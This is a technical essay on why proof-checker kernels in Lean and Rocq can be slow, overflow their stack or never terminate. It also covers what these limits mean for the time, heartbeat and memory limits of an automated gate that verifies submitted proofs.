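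The other two tests with a single clear mechanism concern beta reduction, the step that applies a function to its argument. *Test "perf/church-numerals"* compares 120 × 121 with 121 × 120, representing each number k as a function that applies another function k times. Each side takes 14,520 beta steps, and the steps have no common parts to share. There is almost nothing to unfold, so it hardly matters which side the checker chooses to unfold.

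*Test "perf/beta-ladder"* nests 2,000 functions inside one another, each applied to 0. It needs only 2,000 beta steps, but each one acts on a large expression. If a checker copies the whole remaining body whenever it fills in a variable, it copies about two million nested functions in total. If it keeps a separate list of variables and their values, it can leave the body unchanged. The official kernel takes 1.67 seconds on this test and 51.3 milliseconds on the Church numerals, which need many more steps, so the number of steps alone is not enough to predict how long a check will take.

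| Arena test | Official kernel's time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| church-numerals | 51.3 ms | 104.4 MB |
| shared-subterm | 61.9 ms | 99.3 MB |
| discarded-argument | 169 ms | 91.6 MB |
| beta-ladder | 1.67 s | 525.8 MB |
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 35.5 s | 7.8 GB |

The last file in the table is the slower of the two 1.2 MB tests compared earlier and the slowest of all 46 performance tests for the official kernel. It takes about 13 times as long as the other, `magma-list-deep-n21`. If the number in the name measures the size of the problem, the time grows roughly as the fifth power of that number. Two measurements can't establish a growth law, but they show the danger of choosing a time limit after testing only small cases.

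### Slow comparisons in Rocq

Test files can make a rare problem look common, but there is evidence that this one affects real work. Jason Gross spent years on slow proofs in Rocq, then called Coq. His *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale* (2021) describes a case from Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates C code for arithmetic on very large numbers, together with a proof that the code is correct.

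The size of each example depended on how many machine words it took to store one large number. With two words, Rocq generated and checked the code in about 14 seconds. With four it took just under a minute, and with eight, the largest realistic target, about 20 hours. The largest example needed 17 words, and Gross never saw it finish. Gross estimated from about a hundred smaller examples that it would take more than four million years.

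The generated code was short, at three lines per machine word. In the largest examples that Gross measured, Rocq generated it in 14 seconds and spent the rest of the roughly 211 hours checking that it was definitionally equal to the verified generator's output.

Gross fixed the problem with a single 21-character command that changes the priority Rocq gives to unfolding one definition. Each extra machine word then multiplied the time by about 1.2 instead of about 11, and Gross's fitted curve gives roughly four minutes for 17 words. The growth was still exponential, but slow enough that Gross left it alone. The theorem was the same before and after, so the four million years did not reflect how hard it was to prove.

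Those 21 characters were hard to find. Gross needed a profiler, which Coq lacked at the start of the project, and a detailed knowledge of how Coq compares expressions. Gross and Erbsen write in *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq* that, in their experience, the cause of a slow automated proof almost always lies in a part of the system far removed from the theorem, and fixing it seldom takes any knowledge of the theorem. This weakens the case for telling provers to repair their own slow proofs, since a prover may understand the mathematics completely and not know what to change.

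Gross found causes other than unfolding in the wrong order. One example is a proof of "True and True and True", continued for n copies. The natural proof term repeats the remaining statement at every step, so True appears about n²/2 times and the checking time grows with the square of n. Gross rewrote the term with local names for the repeated parts, which reduced the occurrences of True to n. The check became about 15 times faster for large n, but its time still grew with the square of n. Checking a short term can therefore take a lot of work even when there is no slow function to compute.

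People who were looking for slow proofs found these examples, mostly in software verification, where programs generate very large terms. An operator therefore can't use them to estimate what share of ordinary proofs will be slow. The examples do show that slow comparisons aren't specific to Lean. Lean and Rocq have separately written kernels with different rules for unfolding, but both let a proof rely on computation that it doesn't spell out.

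### Why no kernel can always be fast

A better kernel could have avoided Gross's 20 hours, but no kernel can avoid every long comparison. Statman (1979), in *The typed λ-calculus is not elementary recursive*, proved this for the simply typed lambda calculus, a language much simpler than Lean's. It has little beyond functions and a way to apply them. It has no recursion, and every computation in it ends. Statman studied the problem of deciding whether two of its terms are equal up to beta reduction.

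No program can decide this for all terms within an elementary time bound, which is roughly a tower of exponentials of fixed height. For terms of length n, 2ⁿ is a low tower and 2 to the power 2ⁿ is a taller one. Any program that always answers correctly will exceed such a bound on some terms, however tall the tower is.

A small example shows where such towers come from. Let `two` be the function that takes another function and applies it twice. Applying `two` to itself gives a function that applies its input four times. The expression `two two two` applies its input 16 times, and `two two two two` applies it 65,536 times. With a fifth `two`, the count is 2 to the power 65,536, which has 19,729 digits. Each copy must work on a different type of function, which the simply typed language allows.

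The size of these results alone doesn't prove the theorem, since a program might compare two such terms without writing out either result. Statman's proof shows that no program can always find such a shortcut. Lean's language includes the simply typed lambda calculus, so the same limit applies to its kernel. The worst case is even slower in Lean and Rocq because they also allow recursion. Gross calls the worst case for such systems effectively unbounded, since a proof can make the checker run any computation that provably ends.

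This means that no reasonable formula based on file size can give a gate a time limit that is safe for every valid proof. The theorem also restricts explicit proof formats, in which the prover writes out every step. Suppose every true equation in Statman's language had an explicit proof whose length stayed within some elementary bound. A program could then decide any equation by trying every proof up to that length. The search would add only one more exponential to the time, so the program would still run within an elementary bound, which Statman showed to be impossible. Some true equations therefore have no explicit proof short enough for anyone to write down. An operator who requires such a format knows how long each check will take, but can never receive a proof of those equations by computation alone.

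Statman's theorem is much less informative about the proofs that people actually submit, because it concerns the worst terms of each length and not how often they occur. Most of Mathlib's proofs check quickly, although the theorem applies to the language they are written in. The slow cases that Gross and others reported are also different. Rocq could have checked Gross's example quickly by another method, whereas no method is fast for the terms in Statman's theorem. You can't tell from a long check alone which of these is the cause.

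### Running out of stack

A comparison can also fail because it is nested too deeply, even if it takes little time. When the kernel compares two pairs, it starts a new comparison for each half and stores its place in the old one on the stack, a region of memory with a limited size. If too many unfinished calls accumulate there, Lean stops with the message "deep recursion detected".

The time a comparison takes can be unrelated to how deeply it nests. Without a cache, comparing t(40) with s(40) takes about 2.2 trillion comparisons, but no more than 41 are unfinished at once. Lean stores a list as a first element followed by the rest, so a simple checker compares the first elements of two lists and then starts a new comparison on the rest. For two lists of 100,000 elements, this takes only a few hundred thousand comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second, but they are nested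 100,000 deep. More time would eventually let the checker finish comparing t(40) with s(40), but it would not help with the lists, which need a larger stack, a checker that nests its calls less deeply, or a different proof.

*Timeout in the kernel* (Baanen, 2022) describes a lemma in the older Lean 3 that failed only because checking it took too long. The elaborator finished the lemma in less than half a second, but the kernel then timed out in a definitional equality check that was only about 150 calls deep. Baanen worked around the problem by splitting the lemma in two.

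In January 2026, Mitra (2026, *v4.27.0-rc1*) reported the opposite kind of failure. A theorem that used to compile quickly had begun to fail with a deep recursion error after an update to Lean. Mitra reduced it to a small example that puts a list of 20,000 zeros into a hash set, which keeps one copy of each element, and then turns the set back into a list. The final list has one element, and the example concerns only that element. The proof contains no instruction to unfold the list's definition, but the kernel apparently unfolded it and reached the 20,000 zeros.

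That small example also failed on the older version of Lean. Mitra then found a variant, with a sorted list taken from a hash map, that compiled quickly on version 4.24 and failed on version 4.27. Nobody in the discussion identified what had changed between the two versions. An update to the checker can therefore make a gate reject a proof it used to accept, even if the proof and the theorem stay the same.

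Changing one digit in a theorem can make its proof fail to check. In *Deep recursion with defeq*, Silváši (2025) reports a theorem about 64-bit numbers whose entire proof was `h`, the name of an assumption. The assumption and the conclusion state the same inequality, one for numbers below 2⁶⁴ and the other for bit vectors, which Lean builds from such numbers. The kernel only had to check that the two were definitionally equal. It succeeded when the constant was 34368 and failed with a deep recursion error when it was 34367 or 34369. The version with 34367 also writes one of its numbers in a slightly different notation, but the versions with 34368 and 34369 are otherwise identical.

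Robin Arnez suggested that the kernel had unfolded everything, perhaps starting with the remainder operation and then multiplication. This is hard to confirm because Lean's kernel produces no trace of its steps. Arnez proposed first rewriting the conclusion with named theorems until it matched the assumption, so that the kernel would have little left to unfold. Silváši replied that proofs could be repaired this way, but that the bigger problem was automation, which timed out when such statements came up inside larger proofs. AI provers that use the same tactics are likely to have similar problems.

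Keizer (2025), in *Tricky `(kernel) deep recursion detected` error*, got the same message when applying a rule that only regroups the steps of a small program. The program contained the number 65537, which had nothing to do with the regrouping, but using a smaller number made the error disappear. Rish Vaishnav traced the failure to a change in when the kernel tries its arithmetic shortcut. After that change, the kernel evaluated part of an expression that it would previously have left unevaluated because it contained a variable.

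Keizer's group worked around the error by hiding constants. They defined a function `hide` that returns its input unchanged, and marked it opaque so that the kernel can't unfold it. A separate theorem states that `hide a` equals `a`, so a proof can remove the wrapper when it needs the number. This replaces an automatic comparison with an explicit step, and it solved the problem in most of the cases that Devon Tuma, another user, tried. But with especially large constants, the tactic that inserts `hide` could trigger the same error before hiding anything.

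## Large numerals, universe levels and reductions that never end

Keizer's error disappeared when a number in the program was smaller, and Silváši's depended on a single digit. Numbers need separate treatment because Lean has two ways of computing with them, one of which is unworkable for large numbers.

### Two ways to compute with numbers

As the example of `2 + 2` showed, Lean defines the natural numbers in unary. Multiplication is repeated addition, and a power is repeated multiplication, with the rules `a ^ 0 = 1` and `a ^ (n + 1) = a ^ n * a`. These definitions suit proofs by induction, but writing a billion in unary takes a billion symbols.

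The kernel therefore stores numbers as binary integers. According to *Natural Numbers* in The Lean Language Reference, only the computer's memory limits their size. Carneiro counts 15 built-in functions, including addition, multiplication and division, that the kernel runs directly on these integers. To reduce `a + b`, the kernel first reduces `a` and `b`. If both results are plain numbers, it adds them with a fast library for big integers. Otherwise it uses the unary definition.

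Reducing the arguments first can waste time. Suppose the kernel only has to check whether `a + 1` is zero, and `a` is slow to compute. The unary rule immediately reduces `a + 1` to a successor, which can't be zero. The shortcut computes `a` in full first.

A fast library is also no help with a number that is too big to store. In binary, 2ᵏ takes k + 1 digits, so a very short expression can describe an enormous number:

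| Expression | Memory needed for the result |
|---|---|
| `2 ^ (2 ^ 24)` | 2 MiB |
| `2 ^ (2 ^ 32)` | 512 MiB |
| `2 ^ (2 ^ 40)` | 128 GiB |
| `2 ^ (2 ^ 48)` | 32 TiB |

### The limits on exponents

Lean has separate limits on exponents in its elaborator, its kernel and its compiled code. The option `exponentiation.threshold` sets the elaborator's limit, which is 256 by default. If an exponent is larger, the elaborator leaves the power unevaluated and prints a warning. A similar option covers left shifts, since shifting a number left by n places multiplies it by 2ⁿ.

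The kernel's limit is a constant in its C++ code. In the 2024 and 2025 source, the kernel used its shortcut for powers only if the exponent was at most 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. In *Large powers of `1` and `-1`*, a discussion started by Liu (2025), Jovan Gerbscheid described the default of 256 as applying to the kernel too, but the user's option doesn't change the kernel's constant.

Compiled Lean code, which includes most tactics, has a much harsher limit. According to Lean's exponent-check documentation, the program aborts if the exponent does not fit in 32 bits, even if the user has raised the threshold. The smallest power of two that triggers the abort is therefore `2 ^ (2 ^ 32)`. In July 2025 Liu found that even `1 ^ 10 ^ 2 ^ 10` triggered it, although the value is 1. The current documentation limits the abort to bases greater than 1. For a gate, an abort is worse than an error message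 because it ends the program, and the operator may learn only that the checker crashed.

All these limits apply to the exponent, whereas the memory needed depends on the size of the result. Consider this expression:

```lean
((((2 ^ 256) ^ 256) ^ 256) ^ 256) ^ 256
```

Every exponent in it is 256, which even the default threshold allows. But 256 is 2⁸, so the five exponents multiply to 2⁴⁰ and the result takes 128 GiB. Eric Wieser suggested in Liu's discussion that Lean should limit the exponent multiplied by the logarithm of the base, which is roughly the number of digits in the result. That limit would catch this expression before any computation began. Lean's heartbeat budget is a weak substitute because heartbeats count small memory allocations, and a huge integer is one large allocation.

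### What happens above the limit

If the exponent is above the kernel's limit, the kernel doesn't give up on the power. It treats `^` like any other function and unfolds its definition. For `2 ^ N`, with N above the limit, the computation goes like this:

1. By the unary rule, `2 ^ N` becomes `2 ^ (N - 1) * 2`.
2. The outermost operation is now a multiplication. Its shortcut needs both arguments as plain numbers, so the kernel sets the multiplication aside and starts on `2 ^ (N - 1)`.
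3. That exponent is still above the limit, so the kernel returns to step 1.

Each round leaves one more unfinished multiplication on the stack. If N is 2³² and the limit is 2²⁴, the kernel would have to stack about 4.28 billion of them before the shortcut applied again. It runs out of stack long before that and reports deep recursion. The limit protects the computer's memory, but a proof that forces this computation still fails because it runs out of stack instead.

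Most proofs about large powers don't need to compute them, and Lean can check such proofs easily unless something triggers the computation. Mehta (2025), in *Proof breaks when I `import Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Nat`*, reported a proof that failed this way. The theorem contains the tower `2 ^ 3 ^ 4 ^ 5 ^ 8` and states a simple fact about remainders, which one lemma from Lean's own library proves for any exponent. The proof worked with no imports. After Mehta imported one Mathlib file, Lean warned that the exponent 390,625 (5⁸) exceeded the threshold of 256, and then stopped at its recursion limit.

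Gerbscheid explained that the import changes which operation Lean uses for `^`. As with `+`, Lean has to find the meaning that fits the types involved. With the import, it finds Mathlib's power operation for any structure with multiplication, applied to the natural numbers, instead of the one Lean defines for natural numbers. The two are definitionally equal, but the lemma uses Lean's operation and the theorem now uses Mathlib's. To match them, Lean reduces the whole expression to head form, which for a power of numerals means computing the number. Raising the threshold helps with moderately large exponents, but no setting makes this tower computable.

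The same thing happened in the kernel seven months later. Tan (2025), in *Deep recursion in mathlib but not in lean core*, was proving that 2010^2010^2010 is at most 2^2^2^2^2^11. The left side is so large that the count of its digits is itself a number with 6,640 digits. The proof, which Joachim Breitner had suggested, needs only small numbers:

1. 2010 is less than 2¹¹, so the left side is at most 2 to the power 11 × 2010²⁰¹⁰.
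2. Both sides are now powers of 2, so it is enough to compare the exponents.
3. Since 11 is less than 2⁴, the exponent 11 × 2010²⁰¹⁰ is at most 2 to the power 4 + 11 × 2010, which is 2²²¹¹⁴.
4. The exponent on the right is also a power of 2, so the proof compares exponents again. 22,114 is less than 65,536, which is 2^2^2^2, and that is at most 2^2^2^11.

The proof worked in a file of its own but failed in Tan's Mathlib file with a deep recursion error from the kernel. Breitner traced the failure to one Mathlib declaration, which registers the natural numbers as a structure with multiplication. With that declaration present, Lean reads `^` in the second way. According to Breitner, the kernel has to check that the two readings agree, and starts evaluating large numbers in the process.

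Breitner also found that changing one line of Mathlib, so that it named Lean's own power function directly, made the error disappear. Tan wasn't sure that this was a good fix. Tomaz Mascarenhas suggested changing the theorem instead, by replacing the top exponents with variables `m1` and `m2` and assuming that `m1` is 2010 and `m2` is 11. The kernel can't compute a power whose exponent is a variable, so it compares the expressions without evaluating them. This worked, and Tan put it into the Mathlib contribution.

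Hiding the numeral follows the same principle as the `hide` function that Keizer's group used. It is less useful at a gate because a prover can't move the main theorem's numerals into assumptions. Comparator requires the submitted statement to be identical to the operator's. The prover can still prove a lemma with variables and apply it to 2010 and 11, but the kernel then has to match the lemma's conclusion with the original statement, and the problem may come back if `^` is interpreted differently in the two.

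The Lean Kernel Arena has a valid test called `nat-shift-huge`, which, judging by its name, shifts a number by a huge amount. The official kernel accepts it in 62.7 milliseconds with 93.8 MB of memory, no more than it uses on trivial files, so it can't have stored an enormous result. Of the 36 checkers in the late November 2026 round, 23 accepted the file, four rejected it, five declined it, two timed out and two crashed.

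Two of the four checkers that rejected it, nanoclo and lazylean, reject no other valid proof in the suite. Nanoclo also checks all of Mathlib in 8.37 minutes, about four times as fast as the official kernel. Checking even a library this large is weak evidence that a checker handles extreme numbers correctly, because ordinary mathematics seldom contains them.

### Comparing universe levels

Every type in Lean has a universe level, which indicates how large the type is. The number 7 has type `Nat`, `Nat` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on. Without levels, a type could contain itself, and the resulting paradox would let anyone prove anything. Lean also uses the notation `Sort 0` for `Prop`, the type of all statements, `Sort 1` for `Type`, `Sort 2` for `Type 1`, and so on. A general definition can use a parameter `u` instead of a fixed level so that it works at every level.

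Lean combines levels with two operations. `max a b` is the larger of `a` and `b`. `imax a b` is 0 if `b` is 0 and `max a b` otherwise. Lean has `imax` because a statement about types of any size is still a statement. *Universe levels*, a chapter of the guide for kernel writers, illustrates this with two types that begin "for all x and y in `Sort 3`". If the rest is `Nat`, the whole type belongs to `Sort 4`. If the rest is the statement `True`, the whole type is also a statement, so it belongs to `Prop`.

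The kernel compares levels when it compares types that mention them. Carneiro defines two levels as equal if they have the same value for every choice of their parameters. This is easy to test for levels without `imax`. A checker can reduce each level to a list with at most one entry for each parameter and one for a constant, and then compare the lists. For example, `max (u + 1) (max u v)` simplifies to `max (u + 1) v`, because `u` never exceeds `u + 1`.

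With `imax`, the value depends on whether the right-hand side is zero, which the checker may not know. To test whether `imax 1 u` equals `u`, it can consider two cases:

- If `u` is 0, then `imax 1 0` is 0, which equals `u`.
- If `u` is not 0, write it as `w + 1`. Then `imax 1 (w + 1)` is the larger of 1 and `w + 1`, which is `w + 1`, so it again equals `u`.

A second parameter doubles the number of cases, because the checker has to split it the same way within each of the first two. With n parameters there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for 10 parameters and more than a billion for 30. Most definitions have only a few level parameters, so checking them would normally be fast, but the theory allows a submission to use 30.

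*Encoding impredicative hierarchy of type universes with variables* (2023) avoids splitting into cases by rewriting each level as the maximum of a set of very simple levels. After a checker removes the redundant members, two levels are equal exactly when their sets are the same. But the set can still grow exponentially. Take this level with four parameters:

```lean
imax (imax 2 (max a b)) (max c d)
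```

If every parameter is 0 or 1, the value is 2 exactly when at least one of `a` and `b` is 1 and at least one of `c` and `d` is 1. To write the value as a maximum of pieces of the form "2, provided that these parameters are non-zero", you need one piece for each way of choosing one parameter from each pair, so four in all. With n pairs, you need 2ⁿ pieces.

Lean's own test avoids this slowdown by being incomplete. Shastri (2022), in *Simplification of imax 1 u*, reported that Lean accepted a definition with the type `True → α` at level `u` but rejected the same definition with `Unit → α`. The second definition requires the equality of `imax 1 u` and `u` shown above, which Lean's simplification rules did not include. Carneiro replied that splitting into cases would be the correct solution but can be slow in some edge cases that Lean's test wouldn't accept. An older external checker, trepplein,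 does split into cases. Carneiro is adding an experimental complete test to Lean4Lean but has not yet finished verifying it.

Checkers still give different answers about universe levels. The Arena has two tests, `imax-nested-absorption` and `imax-right-successor`, for which it allows either answer. The official kernel and Lean4Lean reject both, while 24 of the 36 checkers accept the first and 25 accept the second. Nanoda accepts both. Each file is under a kilobyte, and none of the 36 checkers times out on either, so an incomplete comparison of levels leads to a rejection here instead of a long wait.

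A faster or more complete test is also easy to get wrong, and a mistake can let a false theorem through the gate. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-imax-leq"* contains a proof of a contradiction that depends on accepting `imax u v + 1` as no larger than `imax u v`. When `u` and `v` are both 0, this would mean that 1 is at most 0. A checker that compares only the arguments of `imax` and ignores the `+ 1` will accept the proof, as nanoda did until its developer fixed the error. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-imax-normalization"* relies on a similar error in simplifying levels. All 36 checkers now reject both files.

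Carneiro found another such error in Lean itself while trying to verify Lean4Lean. Triggering it required a level nested about 16.8 million deep, built by repeatedly taking the maximum with 0. This overflowed a counter, and Lean then treated the level as if it contained no parameter, so one could derive that two different levels were equal. Lean's developers changed the code so that Lean crashes on overflow. A gate now gets no verdict on such a file, which is better than accepting a false theorem.

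### Rocq's graph of constraints

Rocq handles levels differently, and its users rarely write them. When a definition needs one type to fit inside another, Rocq records a constraint such as u < v or u ≤ v. These constraints are the arrows of a graph whose points are the levels. The constraints are contradictory if the graph has a loop that includes at least one strict constraint. For example, u < v, v ≤ w and w ≤ u together would make u smaller than itself.

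Looking for such a loop takes time that grows with the number of points and arrows but doesn't double with each new level. Rocq can avoid Lean's split into cases because an ordinary level variable in Rocq can't stand for `Prop`, so whether something is a statement doesn't depend on the variable's value. *Type Theory with Explicit Universe Polymorphism (revised and extended version)* (2022) describes a theory in a similar style, in which definitions can carry constraints on their levels. The theory has maximum and next-level operations but no `imax`, and it expresses l < m as the equation m = max(l + 1, m).

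The drawback of a graph is that it can grow very large in a big development. Each definition can add levels and constraints, and each use of a general definition can add a fresh copy of its constraints. Rocq has to keep the whole graph consistent.

There are few documented cases of universe levels overwhelming a checker in either system. Nobody seems to have published a count for either, and the known problems with levels in Lean are mostly refusals like Shastri's and errors like nanoda's. Exponential growth in Lean's levels is therefore a theoretical risk, whereas large numerals have already broken ordinary proofs. An operator might encounter that growth in a hostile submission or after switching to a checker that splits into cases.

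### No program can decide definitional equality

The computations described so far would finish given enough time and memory, but some computations in Lean would never finish. In *lean's type theory*, Carneiro (2018) announced a proof that definitional equality in Lean is undecidable, meaning that no program can stop with the right answer for every pair of expressions.

The proof uses accessibility, which Lean needs for recursive functions that don't simply count down to zero. Given an ordering, an element is accessible if every element below it is accessible. A function can take as an extra argument a proof that its input is accessible. Each recursive call moves to a smaller element and removes one layer of the proof, so the recursion must end.

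Let M be any computer program, and let `search n` return 0 if M has stopped by step n and call `search (n + 1)` otherwise. The input increases with each call, so the definition uses a reversed ordering in which n + 1 counts as below n. No number is accessible in this ordering, because 0, 1, 2 and so on go down forever. A theorem can still assume a proof `h` that 0 is accessible, and a checker has to handle theorems with false assumptions.

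By proof irrelevance, `h` equals any other proof of the same statement, including one with a visible outer layer, so `search` can remove that layer and take a step. The same applies at every later step, so `search 0 h` is definitionally equal to 0 if and only if M eventually stops. A program that could decide every such equality could decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

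Lean's kernel avoids this endless search by taking a step only if it can see the outer layer of the proof. Since `h` is just an assumption, the kernel doesn't start. The price is that its comparisons don't always chain together:

1. Let A be `search 0 h`, and let B be the same expression with `h` replaced by a proof whose outer layer is visible. The kernel accepts A and B as equal, because they differ only in a proof.
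2. Let C be the result of one step from B. The kernel accepts B and C as equal by computing.
3. The kernel rejects the direct comparison of A with C, because it can neither take a step from A nor see that it should go through B.

The Arena has three files named `alg-conv-trans-acc`. Judging by the names, one is for such a comparison as a whole and the other two are for its halves. The official kernel accepts both halves but rejects the whole.

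This kind of rejection seems rare in practice. In *The axiomatic details of Lean*, a discussion started by Kupiainen (2019), Floris van Doorn said he had never run into it and didn't know of a case in Mathlib. Chris Hughes thought it happened quite often with recursion on accessibility proofs but almost nowhere else. These are recollections from 2019, before AI systems wrote many Lean proofs. Van Doorn also pointed out that a proof's author can always add detail to help the checker, for example by naming the intermediate expression B.

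### A term that reduces to itself

A checker can stop early and reject, so undecidability alone doesn't show that Lean's kernel ever runs forever. *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) gives an explicit term whose reduction never ends. The term uses a function called `cast`, which turns a proof of one statement into a proof of another, given a proof that the two statements are equal. If the two are already the same statement, `cast` returns the proof it received without inspecting the proof of equality.

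Let `Absurd` be the statement that every statement is true, and let `Fine` be the statement that `Absurd` implies `Absurd`. Their first example assumes, falsely, that all statements are equal. It has two parts:

- `delta` is a proof of `Fine`. It takes a proof `z` of `Absurd`. Since `z` proves every statement, it also proves `Fine`, so `delta` applies that proof of `Fine` to `z`. In symbols, `delta z` is `z Fine z`.
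- `omega` is a proof of `Absurd`. For any statement A, it uses `cast` to turn `delta` into a proof of A, which the false assumption allows.

Applying `delta` to `omega` starts a loop:

1. By the definition of `delta`, `delta omega` becomes `omega Fine omega`.
2. By the definition of `omega`, `omega Fine` becomes `delta` with a `cast` from `Fine` to `Fine`.
3. That `cast` has the same statement on both sides, so it disappears and leaves `delta omega`.

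The term is back where it started, so the reduction never ends. Abel and Coquand's second example removes the false assumption. It uses only propositional extensionality, the axiom that two statements are equal if each implies the other. This is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so a gate's check for forbidden axioms wouldn't catch the example. The loop may keep a checker running forever, but it doesn't make Lean inconsistent or cause the checker to accept a false theorem.

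Because of proof irrelevance, Lean's kernel normally doesn't need to reduce proofs. Abel and Coquand therefore left open whether their loop made type checking undecidable. But Carneiro gives a few lines of Lean in which comparing ordinary numbers leads into the loop. The code defines a statement `Foo` with a single way to prove it, builds a proof `foo` from the endless term, and then defines a number by cases on `foo`, with 1 as the value in the only case. The theorem states that this number equals 1, and the proof is `rfl`.

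To compute the number, the kernel has to reduce `foo` until its outer layer is visible, which never happens. The theorem is still true, and its two sides are even definitionally equal in Lean's theory, because `foo` equals any other proof of `Foo`, including one with a visible outer layer. A proof by cases on `foo` would avoid the loop.

The 24 KB Arena file on which the official kernel times out is probably of this kind, since its name ends in "no-whnf", for "no weak head normal form", which describes a term that can never reach head form. A second file, of 32.2 KB, has a similar name and the same results. On each file, 15 checkers accept, 13 time out, four reject, and the rest decline or crash. The official kernel's development version from 14 November 2026 accepts both. A checker can therefore avoid a particular endless reduction by taking a different route, but no change to the kernel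 can ensure that it finds the right route in every case.

Other proof assistants restrict what a program can do with a proof. Agda and, optionally, Rocq have a kind of statement whose proofs are all equal but can't be used to `cast` between ordinary types. Abel and Coquand report a formal proof that every reduction ends under this restriction, for a version in which statements can't range over all statements. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether every reduction also ends when statements can do so. If Lean adopted this restriction, its users would lose computations that they now get automatically, and even a guarantee that every reduction ends wouldn't rule out the enormous running times in Statman's theorem.

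### Why no finite budget is enough

When a kernel is caught in Abel and Coquand's loop, a larger budget only delays the timeout. Even for a better kernel, Statman's theorem rules out any tower of exponentials of fixed height as a bound on how long it may need to run. If the checker must accept all the equalities that hold in Lean's theory, Carneiro's undecidability result rules out every bound that a computer can calculate.

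Carneiro (2018), in *unique typing*, describes a procedure that can confirm definitional equalities but may run forever when two expressions are not equal. If an operator had a formula for how long the procedure could take to confirm that any two equal expressions were equal, the operator could run it for that long and conclude that the expressions were different if it had not confirmed equality. That would decide definitional equality, which is impossible, so the time needed to confirm true equalities must grow faster than any formula a computer can evaluate.

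A checker can always stop if it is allowed to fail on some valid proofs. Lean4Lean allows at most 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds and then reports a deep recursion error. Carneiro found this sufficient for all of Mathlib. But the limit covers nesting, not total work, so a slow comparison with little nesting can still run for a long time. Carneiro calls the worst case for comparing expressions "galactically large" and designed Lean4Lean for real projects, not hostile inputs. An operator who needs an answer by a certain time must therefore set a separate time limit, which will also exclude some valid proofs.

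## What Lean's heartbeat, recursion and memory limits stop, and what they miss

Lean has built-in limits on work, recursion depth and memory. They mainly help people who write proofs in an editor, where a runaway tactic is a nuisance and the user can restart Lean. A gate, however, needs limits that cover the kernel as well as the elaborator and that hold even if a submission contains code meant to get around them.

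### What a heartbeat counts

Lean spends much of its time building expressions. To form `f a`, for example, it allocates a small object in memory that points to `f` and `a`. Lean's *Timing* defines the heartbeat count as the number of small allocations the current thread has made. A thread is a sequence of instructions, and a program can run several threads at once.

Lean's `maxHeartbeats` option is measured in thousands of small allocations, so the default of 200,000 allows 200 million.

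In *Heartbeats*, Dorais (2021) asked when the count restarts. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, replied that it restarts before each command, such as a definition or a theorem. The underlying counter keeps rising, so Lean stores its value at the start of the command as `initHeartbeats` and compares the increase with the limit. If the counter is at 740 million when a theorem begins, the default limit lets Lean work on that theorem until the counter passes 940 million.

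A slow laptop and a fast server take different amounts of time to check the same proof, but they make the same memory allocations in the same order. Both should reach the heartbeat limit at the same step if they run the same version of Lean with the same libraries. OCaml's *Memprof-limits* documents a similar limit for programs in OCaml, the language Rocq is written in. It warns that a different compiler version or optimisation setting can change how much a program allocates. Even so, an allocation limit is much more portable than a limit in seconds, such as the one Rocq's `timeout` tactic sets.

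A proof's heartbeat count also changes when the libraries it uses change. Morrison (2023) objected to exact limits such as 1,643,256 in *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, because a small edit elsewhere in Mathlib can push the proof over the limit. Morrison recommended doubling 200,000 until the proof fits, which here gives 3.2 million. Jireh Loreaux thought a margin of 10% to 20% was enough. A gate that pins its Lean and Mathlib versions avoids this problem until it upgrades.

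Kyle Miller said in the same discussion that the counter also includes comparisons of expressions. This makes it a better measure of a long check, since comparing two existing expressions may not create new objects.

### Where Lean checks the count

Lean enforces its limit of 200 million allocations only when the running code checks the count. Aniva (2024), in *Execute monad with timeout*, asked how to run Lean code with a time limit. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, replied that a heartbeat limit would work if the code called `Core.checkSystem` often enough, and that all the fundamental functions that tactics are built from do this.

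When a check finds the count over the limit, Lean raises an error such as "(deterministic) timeout at `isDefEq`", where `isDefEq` is the elaborator's function for testing definitional equality. The error names the operation that was running when Lean detected the overrun, which may not be the one that did most of the work. Lean abandons that command and the build fails, so a gate that compiles the submission first never reaches the replay.

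### The limit in the kernel and in replay

During ordinary compilation, the heartbeat limit also applies to the kernel. In an older version of Lean, the function that adds a declaration skips the kernel check if the option `debug.skipKernelTC` is on. Otherwise, it passes the declaration and the heartbeat limit to the kernel. In a more recent version, the function still receives the user's options, and it also accepts a cancellation token, which another part of the program can use to request that the check stop.

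Replay works differently. The Lean developers' tool lean4checker replays compiled files, using code that is part of Lean itself (Morrison, 2024, *Lean.Replay*). SafeVerify, the checker in the h1 loop, uses the same code, according to its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index. Comparator appears to use it too. When Jason Gross reported a Comparator error in Lean's community chat in December 2025, Böving suspected that lean4checker's replay system was the cause.

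In Lean's documentation from the second half of 2026, the replay function takes only two inputs, a table of new declarations and the environment to add them to. It takes no options, heartbeat limit or cancellation token, so a `set_option` line in a submission can't change the heartbeat limit during replay. The replay code must use either a fixed limit or none, and the documentation doesn't specify which.

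If replay uses the default limit of 200,000 heartbeats, a proof that needed a higher limit to compile may fail in replay. If replay has no limit, a submission that turns off the limit for compilation can then keep replay running indefinitely.

The Lean Kernel Arena's results are weak evidence that there is no heartbeat limit. On the two test files that seem to contain an endless reduction, the official kernel ran until the Arena stopped it. A heartbeat limit would probably have ended those runs with an error, if the Arena allowed enough time. But the Arena may not call the kernel in the same way as lean4checker and Comparator do.

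To test an installed version, an operator can take a theorem whose kernel check needs far more than 200,000 heartbeats, compile it with the limit switched off, and then replay it. If replay accepts the theorem, the default limit does not apply to replay. Without such a test, the safe assumption as of December 2026 is that replay has no heartbeat limit.

Comparator has no documented limit of its own. Its configuration file, as described in Lean's documentation, lists the two modules, the theorems, any definitions the solution must fill in, the permitted axioms and whether to run nanoda, but has no setting for time or memory. Nanoda is a separate program, so Lean's heartbeat limit can't limit it. The replay runs inside Comparator's own process. If it runs out of memory, the operating system may kill Comparator, and the gate gets no verdict.

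### Work that the count misses

Even where the heartbeat limit applies, it covers each command separately rather than the whole submission, so a file with 1,000 theorems can make 200 billion small allocations without changing any setting. De Moura confirmed to Dorais that splitting a long proof into lemmas helps it stay under the limit.

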